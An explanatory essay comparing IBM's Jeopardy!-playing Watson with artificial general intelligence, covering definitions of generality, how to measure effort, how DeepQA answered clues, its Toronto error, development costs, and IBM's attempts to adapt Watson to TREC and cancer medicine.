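# How much more work is artificial general intelligence than a narrow system like IBM's Watson?

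## What is being compared, and what does "more work" mean?

Watson is a question-answering computer system that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz show whose clues can come from almost any subject. In February 2011 it played two matches against two of the show's greatest champions: Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million in prize money. Watson won with $77,147, compared with $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter (PBS, 2011).

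Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that could do practically any intellectual task a person can do. Watson could not do this. In NOVA's *Watson on Jeopardy!*, a set of interviews about the machine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks admired how it handled the clue "A garment a small girl would wear on an operatic ship". The clue alludes to a Gilbert and Sullivan opera, and Watson found the answer, "pinafore", in three seconds, but it could not then have talked about the opera. People gave very different answers about how much more work it would take to get from such a machine to a general one, partly because they disagreed about AI and partly because they were answering different questions.

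### Three kinds of system

A narrow AI system does one task, or works in one domain, and people have to redesign it before it can do another. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could not have played even draughts without a new program. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, suggests testing whether a system is narrow by changing its context or specification a little and seeing whether a person has to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did.

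Watson is narrow in this sense because it performed only one task, although it covered many subjects. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, told NOVA that *Jeopardy!* appealed to them because its domain is unusually broad and nobody can predict the topic of the next clue. But Watson had the same task in history, opera and geography, which was to find a short answer to a short clue and decide whether to risk giving it.

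AGI is a system that can do practically all the intellectual tasks people do, at about human skill or better. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The one undisputed example of general intelligence is a human being. An ordinary adult can learn bookkeeping one year and a second language the next through instruction and practice, without being redesigned for the new task.

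A general conversational system, such as ChatGPT, can hold an open-ended conversation on any ordinary subject. This is a lesser target than AGI because much intellectual work is not conversation, so the two need separate comparisons with Watson.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Goertzel calls chatbots "closed-scope" because they handle a huge range of tasks, but only the kinds that people have already written about on the internet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI systems, describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the narrow/general distinction with five degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. A scale is better than two categories for describing how far apart systems are, but it only ranks them, so the step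 from the fourth degree to the fifth may not take the same amount of work as the step from the first to the second.

Definitions of AGI also differ in how well a system must perform. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, and a system might beat the median adult on all ten long before it reached the 99th percentile on all ten. The choice of threshold can determine whether a given system qualifies as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) works through a case in which a strong claim to AGI fails for models tested in 2025, because the definition requires parity with people across the whole range of abilities and the models' abilities were very uneven.

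*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, more radically, that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a definition of generality modeled on humans is inconsistent. Goertzel also grants that no real system, people included, has unlimited generality. The objection seems to be to the word "general" more than to the goal. People can do a long but finite list of mental tasks, and it is reasonable to ask how much work it would take to build a machine that could do them all.

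### Three answers

Some people expected that more of the engineering that produced Watson, such as adding components, correcting errors and widening coverage, would lead to a general system. Others thought this was the right kind of engineering but that a general system would need orders of magnitude more of it. A third group thought the remaining work was of a different kind, so no amount of money spent on Watson's methods would produce a general system. Goertzel has long held a version of this third view.

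Someone who thinks AGI requires a different kind of work from Watson may still think it requires little work, since a missing idea might take three people a summer to find, or it might take a century. A single advance can also need both new ideas and more resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, credits the success of AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, both to new algorithms and to vastly more computation than Deep Blue had.

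### Units of effort

"Work" here means effort, which can be measured in person-years (one person's full-time work for a year), computation (the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs), money, or calendar time. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, Watson took five years and a team of more than two dozen people. The first figure measures calendar time and the second measures team size.

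Suppose a later project to build a general system also takes five years, but uses ten times as many people and a million times as much computation as Watson. The general system is then no more work than Watson in calendar time, ten times as much in person-years, and a million times as much in computation. If the price of computation has fallen a thousandfold in the meantime, the computation would cost only a thousand times as much. These are all correct answers to "how much more work?", so one person can say "about the same" and another "a million times" while agreeing on all the facts.

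The choice of unit can also change a forecast. In 2021 Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that somebody would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He set aside how AI works and looked only at how much effort had gone in without success. His method treats each unit of effort since 1956, when the field is generally considered to have begun, as a failed trial. In the version he favours, if the chance of success on the first trial was 1/X, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(X + n). Failures lower the estimate, but slowly when X is large.

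If each calendar year is one trial and the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success, then after 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for the following year was 1/364. The chance of at least one success in the sixteen years to 2036 was 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Davidson also did the calculation with researcher-years as the unit, which gave 8%, and with computation, which gave 15%. These estimates are higher because Davidson expected the stock of researcher-years and the computation behind the largest systems to grow quickly, so more trials fit into the same sixteen years. Davidson stresses that the first-trial chance is a judgement call, and the percentages deserve little weight as predictions today. But changing the unit nearly quadrupled the central estimate, even though the history of the field was the same.

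New ideas are harder to count than any of this, because nobody can list the missing ones in advance. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, tried to estimate them in 1978. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that success would take five Faradays, two Maxwells, 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding. McCarthy was joking, but he counted new ideas separately from money, which people often fail to do, and implied that the ideas would be harder to get.

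Whatever unit of work we use, we also have to decide where to start counting. Watson's engineers supplied it with Wikipedia, encyclopedias, dictionaries and the books of Project Gutenberg, a free online library. IBM's five years don't include the time that volunteers, scholars and novelists spent writing these sources. Excluding that time is sensible because IBM did not have to pay for it, but a comparison between Watson and a later system is fair only if it excludes the same things for both.

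### Extending the old system or building a new one

Even with the unit fixed, "how much more work than Watson?" can mean the effort needed to extend Watson to more and more tasks until it is general. It can also mean the effort needed to build a general system by any method, including ones that don't reuse Watson.

No amount of work on a propeller aircraft will get it to orbit, because a propeller works by pushing air backwards and there is almost no air at orbital height. Better propellers, lighter frames and stronger engines will take the aircraft higher, and for some years the altitude records will look like progress towards space. Engineers could reach orbit by replacing the propeller, the engine and the wings one after another, but they would then be building a rocket, and an aircraft is an awkward starting point for one. A rocket can work without air because it carries its own oxygen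 and pushes against its own exhaust. Designing one is expensive, but people have done it, and rocket engineers can borrow alloys, instruments and wind tunnels from the aircraft industry.

Building a general system by whatever route is easiest can never take more work than building one by extending Watson, because extending Watson is one of the possible routes. It could take far less. If IBM had found that extending Watson to task after task took little work, that would have been strong evidence that a general system would take little work too. Difficulty in extending Watson is much weaker evidence that a general system would take a lot of work, because a different design might avoid that difficulty altogether.

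The aircraft example cannot settle which of the three answers about Watson was right. We know the physics that limits propellers, but in 2011 nobody had a comparable account of what, if anything, would limit a system like Watson, and much of the disagreement was about that.

### Why conversation once stood in for general intelligence

In 2011 many people would have taken open-ended conversation as a sign that general intelligence had arrived, or nearly so. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, sees neither, and has to say which is which. If the interrogator cannot tell, the machine counts as intelligent. The test is strong because the interrogator can choose any subject, moving from arithmetic to sonnets to jokes,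 so it seems that no specialist program could prepare for it. On this reasoning, a machine would have to understand more or less everything to hold such a conversation.

Observers disagreed about how Watson stood on the Turing test. Dhar (2013), in *Google in Jeopardy*, called it "arguably the first computer ever to pass". MercatorNet's *Has the age of computer overlords begun?* (2011) said Watson could not even enter, because it answered questions one at a time and could not carry on a dialogue. MercatorNet's view is stronger, because Turing's interrogator can ask follow-up questions and Watson could not handle them. Ferrucci did not claim otherwise, describing fluent dialogue with a computer, as in *Star Trek*, as the "motivating vision" and Watson as a step in that direction.

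The history of computer chess was already a reason to be cautious about any single sign of intelligence. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* records that some AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue later won at chess but could do nothing else.

Something similar has since happened to conversation, though less starkly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then picked the one they thought was human. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is statistically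 level with the people. They picked the baseline systems much less often, at 21% for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks back into questions. GPT-4o is far better than ELIZA at almost any intellectual task, so the five-minute test must be measuring something besides intellect, probably a knack for seeming human.

Not everyone accepts that machines have passed the Turing test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for the person. They used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the two experiments do not directly contradict each other, but there is good reason to suspect that the time limit affected the earlier result. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) reports that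 some people think the models passed and are therefore intelligent, some think they passed but are not intelligent, and some think they never passed.

For measuring the distance to artificial general intelligence, it matters more that a model can converse well without having general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities, from general knowledge to speed, each worth ten points. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5, a later model than the one that fooled Jones and Bergen's participants, got 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. A model can chat agreeably for five minutes without that ability, but it would have trouble holding down a job. Different weights would change the 57%, but GPT-5 would fall short of 100% under any weighting that counted memory storage.

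So Watson has to be compared separately with the general conversational systems that companies have already built and with AGI. We can ask how much work the existing systems took, but any estimate for AGI is still partly a forecast, at least under a definition as demanding as that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

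## How did Watson work, and what did it take to build?

Watson ran on DeepQA, a question-answering architecture that IBM's researchers designed for the *Jeopardy!* project. For each clue, DeepQA searched a store of text, collected hundreds of possible answers, scored them in dozens of ways, and combined the scores into an estimate of how likely the best answer was to be right. The estimate mattered almost as much as the answer, because *Jeopardy!* contestants lose money when they answer incorrectly.

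Three people play Jeopardy. The host reads out a clue, and the first player to press a buzzer afterwards may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to that player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance to answer. On a few clues players bet part of their winnings instead, and in Final Jeopardy, the last clue of the game, everyone has to answer.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clue. Audiovisual clues ask about a picture or a recording, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber. Special-instruction clues need a spoken explanation from the host. In the category "Decode the Postal Codes", for example, the host explains that each clue is a word made of two postal abbreviations and that players have to name the states. The answer to "Vain" is Virginia and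 Indiana.

Watson was not given clues that came with special instructions, which made its task narrower. This matters for a comparison with AGI because a person can start on a new kind of puzzle after one sentence of explanation. Watson did face the show's recurring puzzles, which its engineers could prepare for. In "Rhyme Time", for example, the place where Pelé stores his ball is a "soccer locker".

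### The target and the starting point

The team's main measure was precision at a percentage answered, which is the share of answers that are right when a system answers only a set percentage of the questions, choosing those it is most confident about. A system that can get 40 questions out of 100 right has a precision of 40% if it answers them all. If it answers only 50 and its confidence estimates are perfect, those 50 include all 40 that it can get right, so its precision is 80%. If its confidence estimates are worthless, its precision stays at about 40% however few questions it answers.

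Ferrucci and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. During his 74-game streak, Jennings answered 62% and got 92% of those right. These figures understate what the champions knew, because they could answer only when they beat two rivals to the buzzer. The researchers estimated that a machine would need to answer about 70% of clues with better than 80% precision, in three seconds or less.

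IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups compared their systems on a shared set of questions, and it got about a third of those questions right. The Watson team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues, of which it got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, it got fewer than half right. OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, got 45% of one year's TREC questions right but less than 15% of *Jeopardy!* clues.

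The text that PIQUANT searched contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, so missing facts do not explain these scores. The wording of the clues is a more likely cause. *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns and allusions, whereas TREC's questions were simply worded. TREC also gave each system a week to answer 500 questions.

The 13% is a slightly unfair starting point. Ferrucci and colleagues wanted only a baseline, so they kept the effort small, and they grant that more tuning would have raised it. Wolfram (2011), in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, reports that an even simpler method did somewhat better. His company entered clues into a leading search engine, and the title of the first result gave the right answer about 20% of the time. But the search engine could search the whole web, while the contest rules barred Watson from the internet.

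The team first spent many months trying to improve on PIQUANT. They programmed algorithms from the research literature and fitted them into the standard design, with no significant effect. They eventually replaced nearly everything, including the way they worked together, and adopted DeepQA in the last quarter of 2007.

### One clue from start to finish

Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whose successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned him a month after he resigned.

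Watson began with question analysis. It parsed the clue's grammar and looked for the focus, the part that can be replaced with the answer to make a plain statement. Here the focus is "He". Watson also looked for a word indicating the type of answer. "He" indicates only that the answer is male, while a clue about castling in chess contains the more helpful phrase "this maneuver". Watson could also split a clue in two at this stage. One clue asked for the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so Watson had to find the four countries before comparing their positions.

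Next, Watson ran several search engines over the text that the team had collected, and queried some databases. The team wanted this step to miss as little as possible, so they let it produce several hundred candidate answers, most of them wrong. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. Later steps had almost no chance of helping with the other 15%. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, because the clues drew on so many kinds of fact and expressed them in so many ways.

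Examining every candidate closely would have taken too much computation, so Watson first ran some lighter tests, such as estimating whether the candidate was the right type of thing, and let about 100 candidates through. The team called this soft filtering because the candidates that failed skipped the close examination but still went into the final ranking.

For each candidate that passed, Watson searched again, this time for passages that contained both the candidate and words from the clue. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then assessed the evidence. One counted the words the clue and the passage shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another measured the longest stretches of matching text, such as the date. Ford and Nixon appear in the same sentence, so they got nearly identical scores on both tests. Another program compared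 the logical structure of the clue and the passage by representing each as a graph of who did what to whom. Nixon receives the pardon in both, so he scored higher than Ford.

Other scorers assessed time and place. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a check on dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile, but geographical and other evidence put Argentina ahead.

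Watson then merged candidates that named the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so it could combine their scores. This did not always work. A critic in The New Atlantis (2011) noticed that on one televised clue Watson listed "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn" as separate answers.

For each new clue, the last step turned all the scores into a ranking of the possible answers and a confidence, which was the estimated probability that the top answer was right. Some scores were probabilities, some were counts and some were categories, so the team used machine learning to weigh them. They ran Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers, and a learning program found the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. It learned different weights for different kinds of clue, because a score that helps with a factual clue may be useless for a puzzle.

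Watson buzzed if this confidence was above a threshold. The threshold went up when Watson was ahead and down when it was behind, according to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), an account of a talk by Ferrucci. A separate set of programs made such strategic decisions, including how much to bet and which clue to pick. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues developed these programs over millions of simulated games, as they describe in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014). The simulator contained no clues or answers. It treated each player's buzzes and mistakes as random events, with odds that the researchers took from thousands of past episodes. This work helped Watson win, but it would not have helped it hold a conversation.

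Watson's speed also helped. Answering one clue could take two hours on a single processor core, but Watson could score each candidate answer independently, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 cores in 90 servers. Split evenly, two hours of work comes to 2.5 seconds per core, close to Watson's average of three seconds per clue.

Once its confidence in an answer was high enough, Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that Watson beat Jennings and Rutter to the buzzer on 24 of 30 clues in one round, and that the researchers acknowledged its speed gave it an advantage. The winning margin is therefore a poor measure of how much better Watson was at answering questions. The team's tests on thousands of unseen clues are much better evidence, and all the accuracy figures below come from such tests.

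### No silver bullet

Ferrucci wrote in NASA's *ASK Magazine* that the design was based on the assumption that there would be "no silver bullet", no single algorithm that could solve question answering. Researchers could therefore work separately on competing algorithms, and the learned weights would determine how much each one counted.

Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, removed parts of the system to measure how much they contributed to its accuracy. When it had to answer all 3,508 unseen clues in the test, the full system got 71.1% right. Without any of its 50 evidence scorers, it got 50.0%. The scorers together added 21.1 percentage points, but removing any single one never lowered accuracy by as much as one point, and the loss was usually too small to detect. The 16 scorers that checked the type of the answer added nearly five points as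 a group, and the best one could provide three of those points alone.

This fits Ferrucci's assumption and shows how much the scorers overlapped. Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge that does not depend on any one cable. The overlap made the system robust, but it also meant a new scorer usually added little, because existing scorers already picked up most of what it could detect.

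Without its evidence scorers, Watson still scored 50.0%, nearly four times PIQUANT's score, although on a different sample of clues. Much of the improvement seems to have come from changes to the other stages, such as better analysis of the clue, a larger collection of text and a wider search.

### The Toronto error

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first televised game. The Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

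Gianchandani gives Watson's confidence as 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. eWeek puts it at about 30% for Toronto. Both Toronto figures are low, and the question marks were there to show that. Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but it had to answer in Final Jeopardy.

Most people would rule out Toronto because it is in Canada. Watson had no rule that an answer in the category "U.S. Cities" must be a US city, because the team had deliberately left out such rules. Earlier in the project, Watson had repeatedly failed to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", so Ferrucci told the team to add a filter that allowed only the twelve months. Watson then missed the clue "Muslims may hope this ninth month of their calendar goes by fast", because the filter excluded Ramadan.

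Category titles are an unreliable guide to the answer. Ferrucci told Markoff that in past clues under titles like "U.S. Cities" the answers included countries, European cities, people and mayors. The learning process had therefore given the category little weight, and Toronto's being in the wrong country counted as one weak piece of evidence among many. Some of the other evidence was misleading. Several places in the United States are called Toronto. According to *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* (Time, 2011), Ferrucci also pointed out that the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team. He thought Watson would have given more weight to US cities if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city".

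A human player doesn't need a general policy on how far to trust categories, because he or she can read the category and the clue together and work out what that clue requires. Watson could not do this reliably, and neither a strict filter nor a learned weight was an adequate substitute. Ferrucci told Markoff, "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there."

The mistake cost Watson only $947. Players bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so the small bet did not reflect low confidence in its answer, Toronto.

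The critic in The New Atlantis collected more than a dozen other errors and weak guesses from the broadcasts. Watson answered "leg" when asked for the anatomical oddity of a gymnast who won gold in 1904, but the oddity was that he was missing a leg. It answered "Picasso" when asked for a period of art. The critic concluded that Watson was essentially a search engine with some basic language processing, and that it did well only when a clue contained distinctive keywords.

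That is fair about the errors but too harsh about the system. Wolfram's experiment gives an idea of what a search engine could do without much help, and 20% is far below 71%. A reader of The New Atlantis similarly argued that finding a page that contains the answer is much easier than giving the answer.

One of the errors on the critic's list had a different cause. Watson did not receive the other players' answers, so after Jennings wrongly answered "the twenties" to a clue, it buzzed in with "1920s". The repetition looked absurd on television, but Watson's engineers could probably have fixed the problem without much trouble.

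### Fast progress, then slower

DeepQA improved quickly at first. By the middle of 2008 it was getting more than half of all clues right. By the end of that year it could answer 70 out of every 100 clues and get about 49 right and 21 wrong, a precision of about 70%. By 2010 its precision on the same share of clues was about 85%, or about 60 right and 10 wrong. The later work added about ten right answers per hundred clues, many fewer than the earlier work had, but it also halved the wrong answers, which was very valuable because the game penalises them. In 2010 Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants, and it still needed to improve before it could face the best.

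Ferrucci and colleagues reported in the same year that progress had been slowing in recent months. The remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialised that solving one would help with only a few clues.

Ferrucci's example of a difficult problem is a clue about a man who heard that searchers had found George Mallory's body and told reporters he still thought he was first. Mallory died on Mount Everest in 1924, and the answer is Edmund Hillary, who climbed it in 1953. The clue mentions neither Everest nor climbing, so Watson had to find the connection to Everest before it could look for the answer.

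Before working on any problem, Watson's team estimated how often it mattered, partly to avoid what they called "mole whacking", or building a solution for one tiny class of error after another. Brown and colleagues describe a clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* in which a father disinherits his son, the hero, because the son loves "her". Players had to name the woman, but the clue also contained "his", and Watson could not tell which pronoun stood for the answer. The team dropped the problem because such clues were extremely rare, although it had looked like a general weakness in handling language.

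The Watson team had to handle some rare types of clue. Puzzles made up only 2% to 3% of clues, but Jeopardy! usually put five of them together in one category, and missing all five could lose a game. The team also discovered, after one scientist sorted the test clues by date, that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show's writers began to make them quirkier.

Despite the slowdown, the team reached its goal in about the time it had predicted. Most of the people IBM's executives had offered the project to thought it was impossible, but Ferrucci's group did a feasibility study at the end of 2006 and concluded that the project should take three to five years. It took about four. The forecast had some advantages that a forecast of AGI would lack: the forecasters were experienced in the field, had a single task with a clear measure of success, and could see how well human champions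 did on that measure.

### Adding up the effort

Ferrucci and colleagues put the core team at about 20 people for about three years up to 2010, or about 60 person-years. For the whole project, Ferrucci began with about a dozen people and, by his account, ended with 25 after almost four years. Steady growth from 12 to 25 people over four years would come to about 74 person-years, and the total would be close to 100 if all 25 had been there from the start. A reasonable estimate for the core team is therefore 60 to 100 person-years. IBM's figure of five years probably counts from 2006, when Ferrucci proposed the project.

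Watson's developers wrote over 500,000 lines of code in more than 130 components, but *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes experimental research as the most expensive part of the process. Researchers studied Watson's errors, thought of a new algorithm, tested it, and kept it only if the whole system improved.

This took a great deal of computation. By 2010 the team had run more than 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 CPU-hours each (a CPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). That is about 11 million CPU-hours, or 1,250 years on one processor. Ferrucci (2010), in slides also titled *Building Watson*, reports about 1,500 development cores, which would have taken ten months of nonstop running to do this much work. He also gives a later count of more than 8,000 experiments, which would make about 16 million CPU-hours if the average stayed the same.

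A rough count of processor cycles makes comparison with later systems easier. At 2.6 billion cycles per second, the speed of a core mentioned in the slides, 11 million CPU-hours is about 10^20 cycles. The number of arithmetic operations could be several times higher or lower, because a processor can do more than one operation in a cycle but can also spend many cycles waiting for data.

Playing the game took very little computation compared with developing Watson. IBM used about 2,500 cores for Watson in 2010 and 2,880 in the televised match. Two games have at most 122 clues, and 2,880 cores working for three seconds on each would use about 290 core-hours, roughly a seventh of one average experiment. The number of cores got much of the publicity, but it is a bad guide to what Watson took to build.

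All these totals leave out a lot of work by other people. Ferrucci and colleagues thank more than 30 other people at IBM and 13 at universities, and two of Ferrucci's co-authors worked at Carnegie Mellon. PIQUANT, which gave IBM an experienced team as well as a baseline, had already taken 24 person-years. Watson also used free databases that others had compiled, including WordNet, which records how the meanings of English words are related, and DBpedia, which contains facts from Wikipedia in a structured form. Some of the software it ran on was also free.

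Government money had paid for much of the earlier research. Ferrucci's slides partly credit programmes of two US agencies, ARDA and DARPA, for IBM's presence in the field with a competitive system and experienced researchers. Boris Katz of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked on question answering since the early 1980s, and he and an IBM group both took part in a US government programme that began in 2003. In *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011), Katz said that by the middle of that programme "pretty much everything that is used in Watson was already invented".

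Katz's own ideas were among those IBM used, so he had some reason to stress the inventions. But he also credited IBM with carrying them out "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did". By his account, the 60 to 100 person-years went mostly into selection, integration and testing, and do not include the decades of research that produced the methods. The slides report leading scores for some of Watson's language components on standard tests, which suggests that he understated what was new. Either way, the figure measures what it took IBM to build Watson from the methods, people and data available in 2007, and building it without them would have taken far longer.

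## What did it cost to move Watson to other tasks?

IBM first moved DeepQA to another task, the TREC evaluation, in mid-2008, more than two years before the televised match. IBM had developed PIQUANT for TREC. Ferrucci and colleagues report that DeepQA got about 35% of TREC questions right with no changes, and more than 60% after a few weeks' work. The adapted system beat both PIQUANT and OpenEphyra at their own task.

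The IBM team did this work with Carnegie Mellon. They extended DeepQA with the parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that identify the type of answer a TREC question calls for and find things of that type in a text. Then they retrained the final ranking step on TREC questions.

When IBM's engineers repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% on TREC before adaptation and 67% after it. Two years of work aimed at *Jeopardy!* had raised the unadapted score by 16 percentage points, so much of what the engineers built for one task was useful for another. This is the best evidence in Watson's history that gains from steady engineering could spread from task to task.

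It also took very little work. If all 20 members of the core team had spent four weeks on the first experiment, it would have taken about 1.5 person-years, or roughly 2% of what Watson took. But that leaves out the work that went into the borrowed parts. The team could adapt DeepQA in a few weeks because other people had already spent years on TREC.

TREC was also similar to *Jeopardy!*. In both tasks, the answer is a name, a date or a short phrase that some document states outright, and both have many old questions with known answers to learn from. TREC's questions are worded more plainly, which made it the easier of the two in that respect. Ferrucci and colleagues point out that this was just one adaptation experiment.

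### From quiz questions to patients

IBM's next big target was medicine. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, February 2012), a set of slides for IBM, considered which of Watson's abilities would be useful there. Watson's programs for reasoning about time would help because the order of a patient's symptoms matters. Engineers could adapt its geography programs to the human body, to follow a pain that starts in the fingertips and moves up the arm. But they would need new algorithms to match patients' everyday words with medical terms.

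Someone who helped train Watson for medicine divides the work into three parts in slides published by NIST, the US standards agency. Watson needed new content, such as textbooks and clinical guidelines. It needed new training questions, 5,000 of which came from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. It also needed new programs for analysing medical questions, proposing answers and weighing the evidence.

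A typical Doctor's Dilemma question asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease. The answer is the APC gene. Such questions are much like *Jeopardy!* clues with a medical vocabulary, since the answer can be found in a single textbook sentence, and they are usually easier than questions about patients.

*WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 63-year-old with an unexpressive face, difficulty walking and a tremor that began in the left hand two years ago. The question is which part of the nervous system is most likely affected. No document is likely to answer this directly, so one has to work out that the patient has Parkinson's disease, and then that Parkinson's affects the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain. When the IBM researchers asked medical experts how they solved such problems, many drew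 a graph that led from the symptoms through their likely causes to a conclusion.

The researchers built WatsonPaths to do the same. It picks out the findings in the description and queries a medical version of Watson for diseases that could cause them. Each answer becomes a new point on a graph, and Watson's confidence in it sets the strength of the link. WatsonPaths also works backwards from the possible answers, for example by querying which disease is most likely to affect the substantia nigra.

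It then calculates how well the findings support each answer. Suppose the tremor indicates Parkinson's with a strength of 0.8 and the difficulty in walking does so with a strength of 0.4. WatsonPaths treats these as independent reasons, so the probability of Parkinson's is 1 − (0.2 × 0.6), or 0.88. If the link from Parkinson's to the substantia nigra has a strength of 0.9, the probability of that answer is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79. The real graphs contain loops and need more complicated methods.

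Lally and colleagues tested the system on 500 unseen multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation books. Guessing would get 19.8% of them right. A simple search method, which counted how often each option appeared in relevant passages, got 30.6%. The medical version of Watson got 42.0% and WatsonPaths got 48.0%. On the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, the medical version of Watson got 53.8% and WatsonPaths got 64.1%.

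The scores on the full set are inflated because the systems could choose answers from a list. If we assume that a system can work out some answers and guesses the rest, 42.0% corresponds to working out about 28% of them, and 48.0% to about 35%. Watson had answered 71% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly without a list. The comparison is rough, since exam questions for doctors may be harder than quiz clues. But even with medical texts and medical training, this version of Watson reached 48% only after its developers built a second system on top of it.

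Watson still needed more work for medicine. WatsonPaths treats every statement as either true or false, and Lally and colleagues thought explicit reasoning about events and how they relate would take "a major extension". The trainer whose slides NIST published had wanted Watson to have three things that medical students get: book knowledge, a working model of human physiology, and experience with real patients' records. The textbooks and quiz questions supplied only the book knowledge.

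IBM's Ferrucci and Brown wrote in 2011 that moving Watson to a new domain "requires inventing new technologies". But they expected each move to need less research as the stock of algorithms grew, and they considered this essential if Watson was to spread widely. If they were right, and each new domain reduces the work needed for the next, even a very long series of extensions might be feasible.

### Two cancer projects

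In June 2012 the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center signed a contract with IBM for a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was meant to combine patients' records with the medical literature and help doctors elsewhere treat cancer as well as MD Anderson's own specialists did. According to the trade magazine CIO, the project began with one group of blood disorders, then added five more types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years after that.

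MD Anderson extended the contract 12 times and spent about $62 million, of which nearly $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. When IBM ended its support in September 2016, doctors were not using the system to treat patients, which the agreement with IBM prohibited, and nobody had tried it outside MD Anderson.

Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the medical news site STAT that her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes (*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, STAT's investigation in Scientific American). The slides that NIST published describe similar trouble with other hospitals' records. Doctors abbreviated inconsistently and pasted the same text into note after note. They added problems to a patient's list but rarely removed any,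 so some lists were contradictory. *Jeopardy!* clues can be very strange, but professionals write them, and they all have the same form.

Chin's other difficulty was a shortage of data. She wanted Watson to find patterns that the specialists had missed, such as a group of patients who respond unusually well to a drug. A hospital might have 10,000 lung cancer patients, which she thought was too few. Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

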